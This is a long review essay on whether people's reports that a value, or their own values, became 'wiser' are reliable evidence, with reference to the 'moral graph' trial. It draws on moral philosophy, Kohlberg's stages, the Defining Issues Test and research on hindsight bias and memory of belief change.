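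Taylor's better reply is to ask each side to explain the other. Someone who has really gained in wisdom should be able to explain why the earlier view seemed right, as Galileo's followers could. His moral example is the gruesome public execution at the start of Michel Foucault's *Discipline and Punish*. People in the eighteenth century also thought pain was bad, but they believed that a terrible crime upset the order of the world and that a terrible punishment helped to restore it. Once people stopped believing this, they lost the justification for the torture but still had the old reason against inflicting pain. We can therefore understand why people approved of such executions without approving of them ourselves. Taylor grants that other causes contributed to the change and that some may have been sinister.

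But explanations of this kind are easy to invent. The mother may say her neighbour is anxious about marks, and he may say she just wants her son to like her. An explanation carries more weight if it fits a difficulty that people had noticed before anyone proposed the new view. The Aristotelians knew they had trouble explaining how cannonballs move. Likewise, the mother may have complained for years that her son worked only while she stood over him, and the neighbour may have seen his daughter drop every new interest within a week.

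In that case both parents may have gained something. Discipline may suit one parent's child and curiosity the other's, or each parent may have found what the other lacked. A value that guided both parents, such as helping a child persist with what she has chosen, would then improve on the two they started with. Some disagreements may still remain. Taylor concedes that people from very different cultures may have too little in common for such arguments to work, and he doubts that we understand what human sacrifice meant to the Aztecs.

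### Can one person compare two ways of living?

Mill's judges have to appreciate both alternatives, and two philosophers have doubted whether anyone can. They criticize the theory that what is good for a person is whatever she would want if she were fully informed. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this theory is unworkable. In *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern reconstructs Sobel's argument as a series of alternatives that all fail.

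A judge who has not lived a certain life may lack information that only living it would provide. If she lives several lives in turn, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. After ten years in a city, for example, she can no longer experience village life the way someone who never left does. If she forgets each life before she begins the next, she ends up with a separate verdict from each life and still needs a neutral way to combine them.

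Connie Rosati raised a related doubt in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), which Norlin (1995) reviewed. Someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop, whereas choosing between peach and liquorice ice cream leaves her tastes unchanged. To appreciate both lives fully, a judge would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference.

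Norlin replies that Rosati has not shown such a judge to be impossible. Rosati's arguments also apply only if the judge must know everything about the options, and Rosati might accept a theory that required only as much knowledge as the person is capable of having. Gwern similarly objects that Sobel's argument assumes a judge who never errs, which no moral theory can supply. A fallible judge who leaves some pairs unranked may still get many others right.

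The comparisons in a moral graph are also much smaller than Sobel's and Rosati's, which are between whole lives. A mother who used to keep her son at his desk can simply notice that he now starts work on his own. This reply is weaker for values that affect everything a person does. The woman in the trial whose card was about religious adherence could not try living without her faith for a month and then compare.

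Rosati's other argument is that a better-informed judgment may not matter to the person it is supposed to guide. In Norlin's example, someone freely points out her friends' faults and does not feel how much this hurts them. A fully informed version of her would feel it and want her to stop, but she may not care what that version wants. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, responds by counting a person's ideals among her motives. If she would like to be a kinder friend, she already has a reason to listen. Without such an ideal, a value that other people judge wiser may give her no reason she recognises.

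### Experiences that change the judge

L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change who they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example. Becoming a parent is another, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience*, you cannot learn from other people's testimony what it will be like to be you once you have a child.

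When people report that their own values have become wiser, they may be judging the change by standards it gave them, which makes their reports harder to use as evidence. A new father may say that time with his daughter matters more than promotion, and that he was foolish not to see it before. He is applying standards that fatherhood gave him, and by his old standards he may have lost his ambition. Mill would call him a competent judge because he has known both lives, but becoming a father also changed how he judges his earlier life.

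The best reply is to look for something that a person can judge by both the old and the new standards. Before his daughter was born, the father may already have regretted working every weekend and losing touch with his friends. If he has now learned to keep time free for people he loves, his earlier self would have had reason to welcome the change. In another of Taylor's examples, Joe resents Anne and so cannot tell whether he loves her. He then realises that a person can love and resent someone at the same time, which settles a question that was troubling him before he changed.

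Some philosophers also point out that people can partly imagine many transformative experiences in advance, so they may have some understanding of who they will be afterward. If a change replaces every standard a person had, their report that it made them wiser is evidence only that they now approve of who they have become.

### Resignation that feels like insight

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) as a model for adaptive preferences, his term for preferences that shift, without the person noticing, because an option is out of reach. A father who has lost every argument about homework may conclude that marks never mattered. He feels calmer without the frustration, so he may sincerely call this wisdom.

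Elster suggests distinguishing learning from adaptation by checking whether the new view survives when the missing option returns, as learning usually does. Suppose a tutor offers to take over the homework. If the father immediately wants good marks again, he had probably just given up, but if he still thinks they matter less than he used to believe, there is more reason to think he learned something. The test is imperfect because resignation can become a habit. Elster also separates adaptive preferences from deliberate efforts to shape one's desires, such as those the Stoics recommended, so not every adjustment to circumstances is self-deception.

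This makes Pete's story seem less certain. His parents had told a social worker that he felt cheated of his rights, and Taylor says that Pete now describes his old feelings in the same way. He may have recognised the truth about himself, or he may have grown tired of fighting and adopted his parents' version. If his siblings remember him demanding privileges because he was the eldest, he probably did hold the confused belief.

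### When a transition is evidence

A report is evidence of a gain to the extent that people make it more often when they have improved than when they have merely changed. The relevant quantity is the ratio

P(report | real gain) / P(report | mere change)

Suppose that 95 of every 100 parents who improved say they became wiser, and so do 85 of every 100 who merely changed. Such a report is then about 1.1 times as likely after a gain as after a mere change. Someone who thought the two equally likely before hearing the report should now put the chance of a gain at about 53%.

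Now suppose the parents also have to name the error they corrected, and someone checks it. If the error is real for 60 of every 100 parents who improved and 10 of every 100 who merely changed, the ratio is six and the chance of a gain rises to 86%. These numbers are invented, but the objections from two-way conversion, transformation and resignation all suggest that people who have not improved often give the bare report too. Those objections are weaker when other people can confirm the error.

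Factual mistakes and contradictions are easier to check than omissions. A teacher can find out whether a boy is lazy or reads badly, and a friend can point out that two of his father's rules contradict each other. But people call something an omission only if they already think it matters. A believer may say that the neighbour's approach leaves out God, and the neighbour will not regard this as an error. Taylor requires that the other person be unable to contest the missing consideration's importance, which excludes many of the omissions people accuse each other of.

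Story judgments can only partly meet this standard. The narrator of the astronomy story says that relying on discipline alone was an error because it left them exhausted. But the narrator is fictional, so participants cannot find out whether discipline caused the exhaustion. They can only ask whether discipline has that effect on people they know.

### What would make the judgments reliable?

When philosophers call a judge reliable, they usually mean that she tends to be right. In measurement terms, that is closer to validity than to reliability. What counts as being right depends on whether there are moral facts.

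Moral realists believe that some values are wiser than others whatever anyone thinks. On this view, a reliable judge tracks which values are wiser, much as a good watch tracks the time. The philosopher David Enoch, quoted in a reader's comment on *Against utilitarianism*, points out that a watch tracks the time only when all goes well, so its owner has reason to keep the battery charged. Judges can fail too, so even 500 people who agree that curiosity is wiser can all be wrong.

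Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts of this independent kind, but many still allow for mistakes. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) discusses subjectivists, who hold that a person's own attitudes make things good for her. They can accept that a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart is mistaken if the two are incompatible and she doesn't know it. A subjectivist can therefore call a wisdom judgment reliable if it matches what the person would endorse with better information.

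Enoch asks why subjectivists should care about better information. If a watch's reading determined the time, nobody would have a reason to replace its battery. A subjectivist can answer that if a woman wants a happy marriage, information about whether she would get one serves an aim she already has.

If the mother and her neighbour knew everything relevant and still disagreed about the same context, a realist would conclude that at least one of them was wrong. A subjectivist could say that each was right about which value was wiser for them. If each was right, an edge that records the majority's judgment would not apply to the minority. But realists and subjectivists can both accept that the father learned something when he discovered that his son reads badly, because he wanted the boy to do well at school even when he was calling him lazy.

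## Can people recognise better moral thinking when they see it?

To test whether people can recognise better moral thinking, a researcher must first say which thinking is better. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg offered a way to do this. *Theories of Development* (Crain, 1985) traces it to his 1958 dissertation, for which he interviewed children and adolescents about moral issues. In his best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. Kohlberg sorted people's reasons into six stages, regardless of whether they thought Heinz should steal. At Stage 1 people want to avoid punishment, and at Stage 2 they look after their own interests. At Stage 3 they want the approval of those close to them, and at Stage 4 they want to uphold law and social order. At Stage 5 they appeal to rules a whole society could agree to, and at Stage 6 they appeal to universal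 ethical principles. Kohlberg believed that everyone moves through the stages in this order, though many stop along the way, and that each stage is a better way of reasoning than the last.

He also thought that a new stage reorganises what the old one contained instead of discarding it. In the moral graph, a wiser value similarly makes clear what mattered in the value it replaces. If people can see which of two stages is better, they may also be able to see which of two values is wiser.

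### Do people prefer reasoning above their own level?

In 1969, Rest, Turiel and Kohlberg found that people rated arguments from higher stages as better and more convincing than arguments from lower ones. *Moral justification of acts judged to be morally right* (Nisan and Koriat, 1989) cites this result and a 1972 experiment by Turiel and Rothman, in which Stage 5 arguments influenced Stage 4 children more than Stage 3 arguments did.

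Walker, de Vries and Bichard reviewed several such experiments in 1984. *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task* (Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden, 2001) reports that people in these experiments generally preferred reasoning from stages above their own and rejected reasoning from stages below. But they could paraphrase statements only up to one stage above their own.

Someone who prefers an argument they can't paraphrase may have sensed that it is better, or may just be impressed by difficult wording. Walker and colleagues criticised the earlier experiments for not ruling out the second explanation and for leaving out some of the stages. In their own study, people compared pairs of statements drawn from five stages, and they still favoured the higher stages after the researchers controlled for the difficulty of the language. Difficult wording is therefore an unlikely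 explanation, but people may have responded to other superficial cues. A statement about human dignity, for example, sounds nobler than one about prison even when both are simply phrased.

### Sorting statements from simplistic to wise

Boom and colleagues came closest to asking people for wisdom judgments. They gave 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian school students sets of nine statements, ranging from Stage 1 to Stage 5 and including the steps in between. All nine statements in a set supported the same action. One set gave reasons for Heinz to steal the drug, another gave reasons for him not to, and a third concerned a promise. In the promise set, the lowest statements appealed to reward and punishment, several in the middle to reputation, and the highest to human dignity.

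Participants sorted the statements in each set from "simplistic" and least sensible to "high-minded", most sensible and wise, whether or not they agreed with the action. The researchers avoided asking which statement was most moral, because Dutch students associate the word "moral" with old-fashioned rules.

For each person, Boom and colleagues calculated the correlation between that person's order and Kohlberg's. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

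| Group | Participants | Average correlation | Clear order up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch students, 1998 | 275 | 0.59 | Stage 4 |
| Dutch students, 1999 | 278 | 0.53 | Stage 4 |
| Russian pupils, about 16 | 93 | 0.42 | Stage 3 |
| Russian pupils, about 14 | 103 | 0.34 | Stage 3 |

A correlation of 0.59 means that a student put roughly seven of every ten pairs of statements in Kohlberg's order. A correlation of 0.34 means about six in ten, and guessing would give five. No other order fitted the answers better overall, so the groups recognised something Kohlberg had described. Individuals were much less dependable. Only two of the 749 participants produced the same ranking for all three sets. This is a harsh test, because nine statements can be ordered in 362,880 ways. But Boom and colleagues agree that individual answers were very noisy and that the pattern appears only in large samples.

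A statement's content could also affect the results. One Stage 3 statement, the only one that appealed to authority and important people, departed sharply from the pattern among the youngest pupils.

Boom and colleagues had predicted that people would rank the highest stages less consistently. They believe that people leave a stage when they notice its limits. For example, a girl who always sides with her own group may realise that everyone else does the same, and that people need rules which hold across groups. She can then see what is wrong with group loyalty alone. But she has not yet found the limits of relying on rules, so she has no good way to compare arguments from later stages. On this theory, people should be consistent when they rank the stages they have outgrown, and rank the stages ahead of them almost at random.

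The results are consistent with this. The Dutch students distinguished the main stages up to Stage 4, but they ranked Stage 5 no higher than Stage 4. The Russian pupils' rankings levelled off after Stage 3. When the researchers regrouped participants by their scores on a separate test of moral development, the average correlation rose from 0.33 in the lowest group to 0.48 in the middle and 0.62 in the highest. Boom and Molenaar had proposed the same pattern for ratings on another test in *A developmental model of hierarchical stage structure in objective moral judgements* (1989), though the effects were weak. Memory may work in a similar way. Narvaez and Gleason had people read moral stories and texts, and found that undergraduates best remembered the lower-stage arguments while graduate students best remembered the higher-stage ones.

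Another explanation for the jumbled rankings at the top is that the highest stages have no true order. Some critics think that Stages 4 and 5 are just conservative and liberal ways of arguing. If so, students who did not rank one above the other were not failing to recognise better moral thinking. Boom and colleagues admit that their data cannot fully exclude this.

### Could a majority find the wisest value?

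If the theory is right, a majority will be good at rejecting poor values and much worse at picking the best of several good ones. For example, if 100 people compare two values near the bottom of a ranking and 80 of them have outgrown the worse one, the better value wins even if the other 20 all choose wrongly.

Near the top, perhaps only ten of the 100 can tell which value is wiser. If the other 90 split evenly, the wiser value gets 55 votes. A large poll would detect that lead. But in the trial with 500 Americans, each edge rested on an average of at most 15 judgments, and a majority of 15 people drawn from such a population would choose the wiser value only about 65% of the time. The 90 might also split unevenly. If 51 of them choose the less wise value because it sounds kinder, the wiser one loses by 49 votes to 51.

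This is a problem for the moral graph, because its proponents reject averages for missing the wisest values, and a developer would train a model on the values at the top of the graph. Their comparison with a recruiter who follows referrals does not solve the problem, because the last referrals must come from people who already think at that level. The Dutch students placed the high statements above the low ones, so a person may know that several values are better than their own without knowing which of them is best.

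Nisan and Koriat's study suggests that asking directly about quality may at least work better than asking what people prefer. They asked 49 pupils aged 16 and 17 to choose between two actions in a series of dilemmas. Four weeks later, they gave each pupil eight of the dilemmas again, said which action the character had chosen, and asked the pupil to defend it as well as they could. In half the cases, it was the action the pupil had rejected. In every dilemma, pupils gave higher-stage reasons for one of the two actions, whether or not they favoured it themselves. Yet on average only 55% of pupils had chosen that action, and in three dilemmas it was the less popular one.

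Two halves of the class favoured much the same actions, so the pupils had not been choosing at random, but their agreement had little to do with how good a case they could make. They also argued better for the side they had chosen, scoring 336 on average against 313 for the side they had rejected. The gap is just under a quarter of a stage on Kohlberg's scale, where a stage is 100 points. A participant who dislikes a value may therefore find fewer good reasons for it, and judge it less wise than someone who lives by it would.

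### The Defining Issues Test

Rest developed the Defining Issues Test in the 1970s to avoid Kohlberg's long interviews. People read a dilemma, rate how important each of 12 short considerations is to resolving it, and rank the top four. In the Heinz dilemma, these considerations include whether the community's laws will be upheld and whether a loving husband would naturally steal. The main score was originally the share of a person's top-four choices that went to Stage 5 and 6 considerations, which researchers call postconventional.

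Kohlberg teased Rest's group that hoping to learn so much from mere ratings was alchemy. In reply, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, point out that recognising something is easier than producing it. You may not be able to recall your telephone number from ten years ago, but you could probably pick it out of a list of five. Narvaez and Bock note that many people show postconventional reasoning on the test, but few do in Kohlberg's interviews.

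Wisdom judgments also depend on recognition. A mother may see that a values card improves on her own even though she could never have written it. But people might pass a recognition test just because they like the sound of an argument they do not understand.

Rest's test checks for this by including some items that sound lofty but mean nothing among the 12 considerations. According to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT*, people who don't understand an argument can't tell a fragment of it from complicated nonsense, so those who rank the nonsense highly are probably choosing by style. Researchers may then discard their answers. *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work*, for example, treats a score above eight on these items as possible grounds for exclusion. A moral graph could use the same check by including stories in which someone adopts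 a grand but empty value.

*Stages of moral judgment development*, the largest analysis of the test, applied item response theory to 55,319 sets of answers. This statistical method places test items and the people who answer them on a common scale. The order of the stages in the data fitted Kohlberg's order well.

A smaller study, Hofmann, Miller and Epstein's *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment* (1984), did not find a clear order among the stages. Earlier evidence for one had come from a sample whose oldest members were seminary students and doctoral students of moral philosophy. Hofmann and colleagues suspected that these people's vocation, rather than their age, explained their answers. They recruited 234 people in three age groups. Most of the oldest group were graduate students of education, many of whom worked in schools. If the stages form a sequence, ratings for neighbouring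 stages should resemble each other most, and a single scale should run from Stage 2 up to Stage 6, with older people further along it. The study could not clearly confirm any of this. The test divides Stage 5 into two halves, and one of them came out lowest on the scale, below Stage 2. The oldest participants scored no higher than the youngest.

Their result is less damaging than it sounds, because the other five categories came out in the expected order, though three were close together. The larger analysis has over 200 times as many cases, so it is better evidence about the average. But even a perfect order would show only that people's answers vary along one dimension, not that people at the high end reason better.

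As evidence for that, the test's defenders cite how scores relate to education and to understanding moral arguments. Education accounts for 30% to 50% of the variation in scores in large samples that range from junior high school to doctoral level. Scores rise by 0.8 standard deviations between the first and last year of college, which would put the average final-year student ahead of about 79% of first-years. Courses in which students discuss dilemmas raise scores by about 0.4 standard deviations, while scores in comparison groups rise by 0.09. People with high scores also do better on tests of whether they understand moral arguments.

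The last finding is the most useful here because it connects what people prefer to what they understand. The link with education is harder to interpret, since college may teach students to reason better about society, or may teach them which considerations educated people are supposed to find important.

### Is a high score just a political outlook?

Emler, Renwick and Malone tested a political explanation in 1983. They had students take the test twice, once as themselves and once as someone with a different political outlook. Moderate and right-wing students scored higher when they answered as radicals. If the test measured the highest level of reasoning a person had reached, these students should not have been able to raise their scores by pretending. Emler and colleagues concluded that differences between adults in moral reasoning are largely differences in politics.

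In *What does the DIT measure?*, Thoma, Barnett and colleagues (1999) accept that instructions can shift the scores but deny that this is direct evidence about the test's validity. Perhaps a conservative student understands a Stage 5 argument but gives it less weight when she answers for herself than when she answers as a radical would. This would explain the result without reducing moral reasoning to politics. It would also mean that a low score doesn't show a lack of understanding, which would make the test much less useful for telling wiser people from less wise ones.

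Rest and colleagues' second defence is that the test measures something distinct from political attitudes. Scores correlate with those attitudes at between 0.40 and 0.65, but they argue that height and weight are also correlated without being the same thing. In their view, left-wing and right-wing politics both have simple and sophisticated versions. They also cite a review of more than 20 studies in which the scores predicted other outcomes even after researchers controlled for political attitudes.

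Han (2023), in *Validating the behavioral Defining Issues Test across different genders*, checked individual questions for bias. He gave a short version of the test to more than 1,300 students at a university in the southern United States and looked for questions that Republicans and Democrats with the same overall level of moral reasoning answered differently. He found no differences large enough to matter in practice, whether he compared students by party, gender or religion. This is good evidence that a few badly worded questions are not biasing the test. But Han used the test itself to judge which students had the same level of moral reasoning, so his comparison would not reveal a bias that favoured liberals equally on every question.

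The moral graph needs a similar check, which the trial's politically representative sample would make possible. If Republicans and Democrats support an edge in similar proportions, politics probably doesn't explain that support.

### Whose moral outlook is at the top?

Carol Gilligan argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that Kohlberg's stages favour men. People who think about a dilemma in terms of care and relationships tend to be scored at Stage 3, below those who think in terms of law or principle, and Gilligan thought more women than men think in terms of care. Women are not at a disadvantage on the Defining Issues Test, where Rest and colleagues report that sex explains less than 0.5% of the differences in scores. But this answers only half of the objection, because men and women could score equally well on a scale that undervalues care.

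Rest and colleagues accept that Kohlberg's approach is most useful for macromorality, which concerns laws, institutions and how strangers cooperate. They distinguish this from micromorality, which concerns how people treat those they deal with face to face. For example, we admire impartiality in a judge, but we expect a father to be partial to his own son. A parent's question about homework belongs to micromorality, so the evidence about Kohlberg's stages gives little support to a ranking of discipline, curiosity and a healthy family environment. The evidence is more relevant to the trial's question about the riot at the Capitol.

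John Snarey's 1985 review found that interviewers rarely encounter Stage 5 or 6 reasoning in any country. Rest and colleagues consider this especially serious because Kohlberg defined the whole sequence in terms of its highest stages. He modelled Stage 6 on the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would agree to if they did not know their position in society. Such reasoning may be rare because it is difficult, or because it belongs to one philosophical tradition. Rest and colleagues suspect that the interview method partly explains the rarity, since interviewers credit people only with reasoning they can explain.

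They also broadened the top level of the scale, postconventional thinking, to include anyone who bases obligations on ideals that others can share and debate. That covers nearly all modern philosophers, from libertarians to communitarians. Kohlberg had assumed that moral development is similar across cultures, but *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (2000), by Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, treats this as an open question.

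The wider definition is still not neutral, because it excludes religious views on which God's will is beyond human scrutiny. The woman in the trial who wrote that a pregnant girl should do what Jesus would want might rank low for that reason alone, however carefully she had thought about her faith. Rest also based the upper end of the scale on an unusual group, the professionals in political science and philosophy who got the highest scores early on. Academics may be good models of moral thinking, but a test that assumes they are cannot serve as neutral proof that they are wiser than the woman.

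### Better reasons and better values

The stages also differ from values cards because they grade people's reasons rather than their values. Kohlberg's scoring manual lists reasons at every stage both for and against stealing the drug, so a person's stage is a poor guide to which action they will choose. Similarly, a father could insist on discipline because the neighbours would think badly of an idle boy, or because his son will need self-control to lead a life of his own choosing. The second reason is better, but the value is discipline in both cases. A father who valued curiosity instead could have equally good or bad reasons.

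Boom and colleagues used sets of statements that all supported the same action on the same issue, so that participants would judge only how sophisticated the reasoning was. This design removed the kind of difference that values cards describe. The result is evidence that people can rank reasons for one conclusion, but participants in the moral graph trial had to rank different things to care about, which is a separate skill.

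Nisan and Koriat describe an earlier study by Nisan that illustrates how easily people can mistake a disagreement about facts for a disagreement about values. Children from Israeli cities shared out rewards according to how much each child had produced, while children from kibbutzim, communal settlements where equality is a central norm, tended to share them equally. Both groups believed that rewards should follow effort, but the city children took output as a sign of effort and the kibbutz children assumed that everyone had tried equally hard. An observer who didn't know this might conclude that the groups had different values and call one group more mature.

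Other disagreements remain after people have settled the facts. *To kill or not to kill*, a review of tests of moral decision-making, rates the Defining Issues Test highly but notes that it is of limited use for comparing people who are already morally mature. Two thoughtful adults may differ because one judges actions by their consequences and the other by duties, and the stages of moral development were never meant to show which is right. Many of the choices in a moral graph probably involve this kind of disagreement.

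### What do people mean by "wise"?

Researchers who study stages give people a scale and check whether they can follow it. Participants in the moral graph trial had only the word "wiser", so the trial's result depends on what they took it to mean. Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024) treat the perception of wisdom as having more than one dimension in *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*. In ordinary usage, too, we may call one grandmother wise because she thinks before she speaks, and another because she notices when a child is upset.

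If a word covers several qualities, people can agree on everything that happens in a story and still disagree about whether the word applies. When a mother gives up her homework rules on impulse, someone who thinks of wisdom mainly as careful thought may say she did not become wiser, while someone who thinks of it as sensitivity to others may say she did, because she finally noticed how miserable her son was. A yes-or-no answer does not show which quality each person was judging. Boom and colleagues' labels, "high-minded", "sensible" and "wise", had the same weakness, since a sensible reason to keep a promise, for example, may not be high-minded.

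Psychologists who measure wisdom have to decide what it includes, and their choices are not neutral either. *Wisdom affinity in the general population* used a questionnaire in which people imagine a serious life problem and rate 12 statements by how much sense they make. The 12 capacities it covers include "value relativism", the ability to see other people within their own value system without losing sight of one's own, and awareness that problems depend on their circumstances. Many readers will agree that these are part of wisdom, but on such a scale the Christian woman's refusal to support other faiths would probably count against her.

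Researchers can also ask people to name someone wise, then give those nominees a test of wisdom. Paul Baltes and colleagues did this in *People Nominated as Wise* (1995), in which participants thought aloud about difficult life problems. The nominees did at least as well as clinical psychologists, who deal with such problems in their work. This is some evidence that people can recognise wisdom in others. It applies only partly to judgments about stories, because someone who nominates a friend or a public figure may know years of that person's conduct, while participants in the trial had only a paragraph about a fictional narrator.

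It also matters who decides what counts as a good answer. A devout town might nominate a pastor because he comforts the dying well. If he thinks that other religions are simply mistaken, he could score low on value relativism, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that his neighbours are poor judges of wisdom.

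## Do people know whether their own values have improved?

People have observed themselves for longer than anyone else has, which is one reason to take seriously their reports of how they became wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues hope to replace the moral graph's generated stories with real ones from users' conversations. If they do, many of the graph's edges will depend on such reports. Researchers can check these reports by recording what people think now, asking again later, and comparing the measured change with the change people remember. No one seems to have done this for values cards, so the evidence comes from studies of attitudes, skills, personality and growth after hardship.

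### Lessons that look obvious afterwards

Many people's accounts of how their values changed begin with something that went wrong. For example, a father might make his son study every evening, see the boy come to hate school, and say he should have seen it coming. He may be showing hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened.

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) had about 370 students in Israel read short descriptions of real events. One passage described a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the passage. Others also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible endings as the true one. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the information in the passage.

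| Ending | Average estimate by students told no ending | Average estimate by students told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

On average across all the passages, students who believed an ending had happened judged it 10.8 percentage points more likely. Believing in a particular ending also changed which facts they thought important. Students who believed the British had won rated the importance of the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while students who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

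Knowing about the problem didn't help much. When Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as if they had not known the ending, the effect was still 9.2 points. In a related study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their predictions. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had.

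FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 experiments, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings over the past fifty years, so the effect is probably real, but 10.8 points may not be a good estimate of its size.

When people report moral learning, hindsight bias makes their earlier error look more obvious than it was. The father may have had good reasons for the evenings at the desk. Perhaps the boy's marks were rising and he complained no more than his friends did. Now that the father knows how it ended, he remembers the complaints as warnings and forgets the marks. What he has learned about his son may be a real gain, but he exaggerates how foolish he used to be and therefore how much he has improved.

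The students in the table all read the same passage, and each group found support in it for the ending it had been given. If the boy had flourished, his father might have found that just as predictable and reported that discipline was the wiser value. A report based on how things turned out is therefore weaker evidence than one that names a mistake the father could have noticed at the time, such as never asking why the boy avoided reading.

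### Remembering an earlier opinion

To know that their values have improved, people have to remember what they used to value. In 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman tested how well people remember their opinions. They asked high-school students about several social issues, including busing children to schools outside their neighbourhood to achieve racial integration. A couple of weeks later, the students discussed busing in groups of people who agreed with one another, except for one person the researchers had planted to argue the other side. Many students changed their minds.

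The researchers then asked the students what they had thought at the start. Dean's *Our Secret Attitude Changes* recounts that students who had supported busing now remembered having opposed it. They also said the discussion had not really changed their views. A control group that had no discussion remembered their original opinions correctly, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the result.

A more recent experiment used a question closer to the parent's in the moral graph trial. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, had American students answer on a numbered scale whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Seven to 11 weeks later, 128 of them read an article that argued for one side, said what they now believed, and tried to circle the number they had chosen at the beginning of the semester.

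The students who read an article against their own view moved an average of 1.79 points towards the other side on a nine-point scale. But they remembered moving only 0.44 points, about a quarter of the real distance. A second experiment with 117 students gave almost the same result, with an actual move of 1.74 points and a remembered move of 0.44. Students who remembered the article better were not detectably better at remembering their old belief.

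These students had changed more than they realised. If people also underestimate how much their values have changed, some who have become wiser will never give an own-change report, because they think they have always held their present view. A mother who now starts from her son's interests may sincerely say that she never cared much about discipline.

Beliefs about spanking are an imperfect comparison for values. Whether spanking works is a question of fact, most of the students probably had no children, and Wolfe and Williams chose the topic partly because students were unlikely to be committed to a view. A woman who left a strict church at 30 is very unlikely to forget that she once belonged to it, but she may still misremember how strict she was.

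### Expecting to have improved

People sometimes exaggerate how much they have changed. In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*, Michael Conway and Michael Ross (1984) randomly assigned students to a study-skills course or a waiting list. All the students rated their skills beforehand. Afterward, those who had taken the course remembered their first ratings as worse than they had been, while those on the waiting list did not. Misremembering where they started let the students who took the course see an improvement, although it had not raised their grades.

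Ross later proposed an explanation for both kinds of error. Ross suggested that people work out their old opinions by starting from what they think now and adjusting it according to whether they believe they have changed, rather than by retrieving the opinions from memory. As *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* summarises the idea, people who assume stability exaggerate how similar they are to their past selves, and those who believe they should have changed exaggerate the difference. The students in the busing study had no reason to expect a chat to change them, while those on the course had signed up in order to change.

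People may assume that their values have stayed the same or that they have changed. Americans tend to think of personality as stable. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. They rated personality traits as changing less than nearly everything else, although data on 166,971 people showed that personality changes about as much as life satisfaction, health or income, and often more. But people expect becoming a parent, recovering from an illness or joining a religion to change a person. People also tell stories about these experiences when asked how they became wiser, so their reports of their own change probably exaggerate it more often than they overlook it.

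Vanity may add to the exaggeration. In studies reported in *From chump to champ* (Wilson and Ross, 2001), people were more critical of their distant past selves than of their current selves, even when ratings they had made at the time showed no improvement since. Wilson and Ross argue that people belittle their past selves to feel good about themselves now. They expect the effect to be stronger for qualities that matter more to a person, and being a good parent or a decent human being matters a great deal to most people.

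Not all the evidence supports this theory. In *Change Over Time*, a student project at Gustavus Adolphus College, participants rated themselves, people close to them and acquaintances as favourably for three and a half months earlier as for the present. That interval may be too short to test the theory, which concerns selves that feel distant, and one student project can't settle the question.

Baldwin, Alves and Unkelbach (2024), in *A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals*, offer another explanation, which does not depend on vanity. They assume that good qualities are common and much alike, while bad ones are rarer and more varied. People comparing two selves therefore tend to find good qualities when they look for similarities and faults when they look for differences. If this is right, the wording of a question can affect the answer. A chatbot that asks a mother how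 she has changed since her son was small invites her to think of differences, and she may come up with faults in her earlier self even if she has no wish to flatter her present one.

People also have a motive to see a change in their values as an improvement when they have made sacrifices for it. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* gives the example of a lawyer who works hard to become a partner, finds the job disappointing, and persuades herself that it is excellent because she has given up so much for it. A father who turned down a promotion to spend time with his daughter is in a similar position. If he decided that the promotion had mattered, he would have to regard the sacrifice as a mistake.

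### Reported and measured growth

Research on posttraumatic growth comes closest to testing people's reports of how they have changed. Posttraumatic growth is the idea that people can come out of a terrible experience with closer relationships, a stronger sense of what matters or deeper faith. Psychologists usually measure this growth by asking survivors, in a questionnaire, how much they have changed in these ways since the event.

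Frazier and colleagues (2009), in *Does self-reported posttraumatic growth reflect genuine positive change?*, had undergraduates describe the same aspects of their current lives twice, two months apart. Between the surveys, 122 of them went through an event they considered traumatic. The growth these students reported was generally unrelated to the change between their two descriptions. Students who reported more growth had also become more distressed since the first survey, so some may have been telling themselves a hopeful story to cope.

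Two months may be too short for growth to appear, but perceived and measured change have not agreed closely over longer periods either. Robins and colleagues asked students how much their personality had changed during four years of college and compared the answers with changes on standard personality tests. The average correlation was 0.22, so the students' impressions accounted for about 5% of the variation in measured change.

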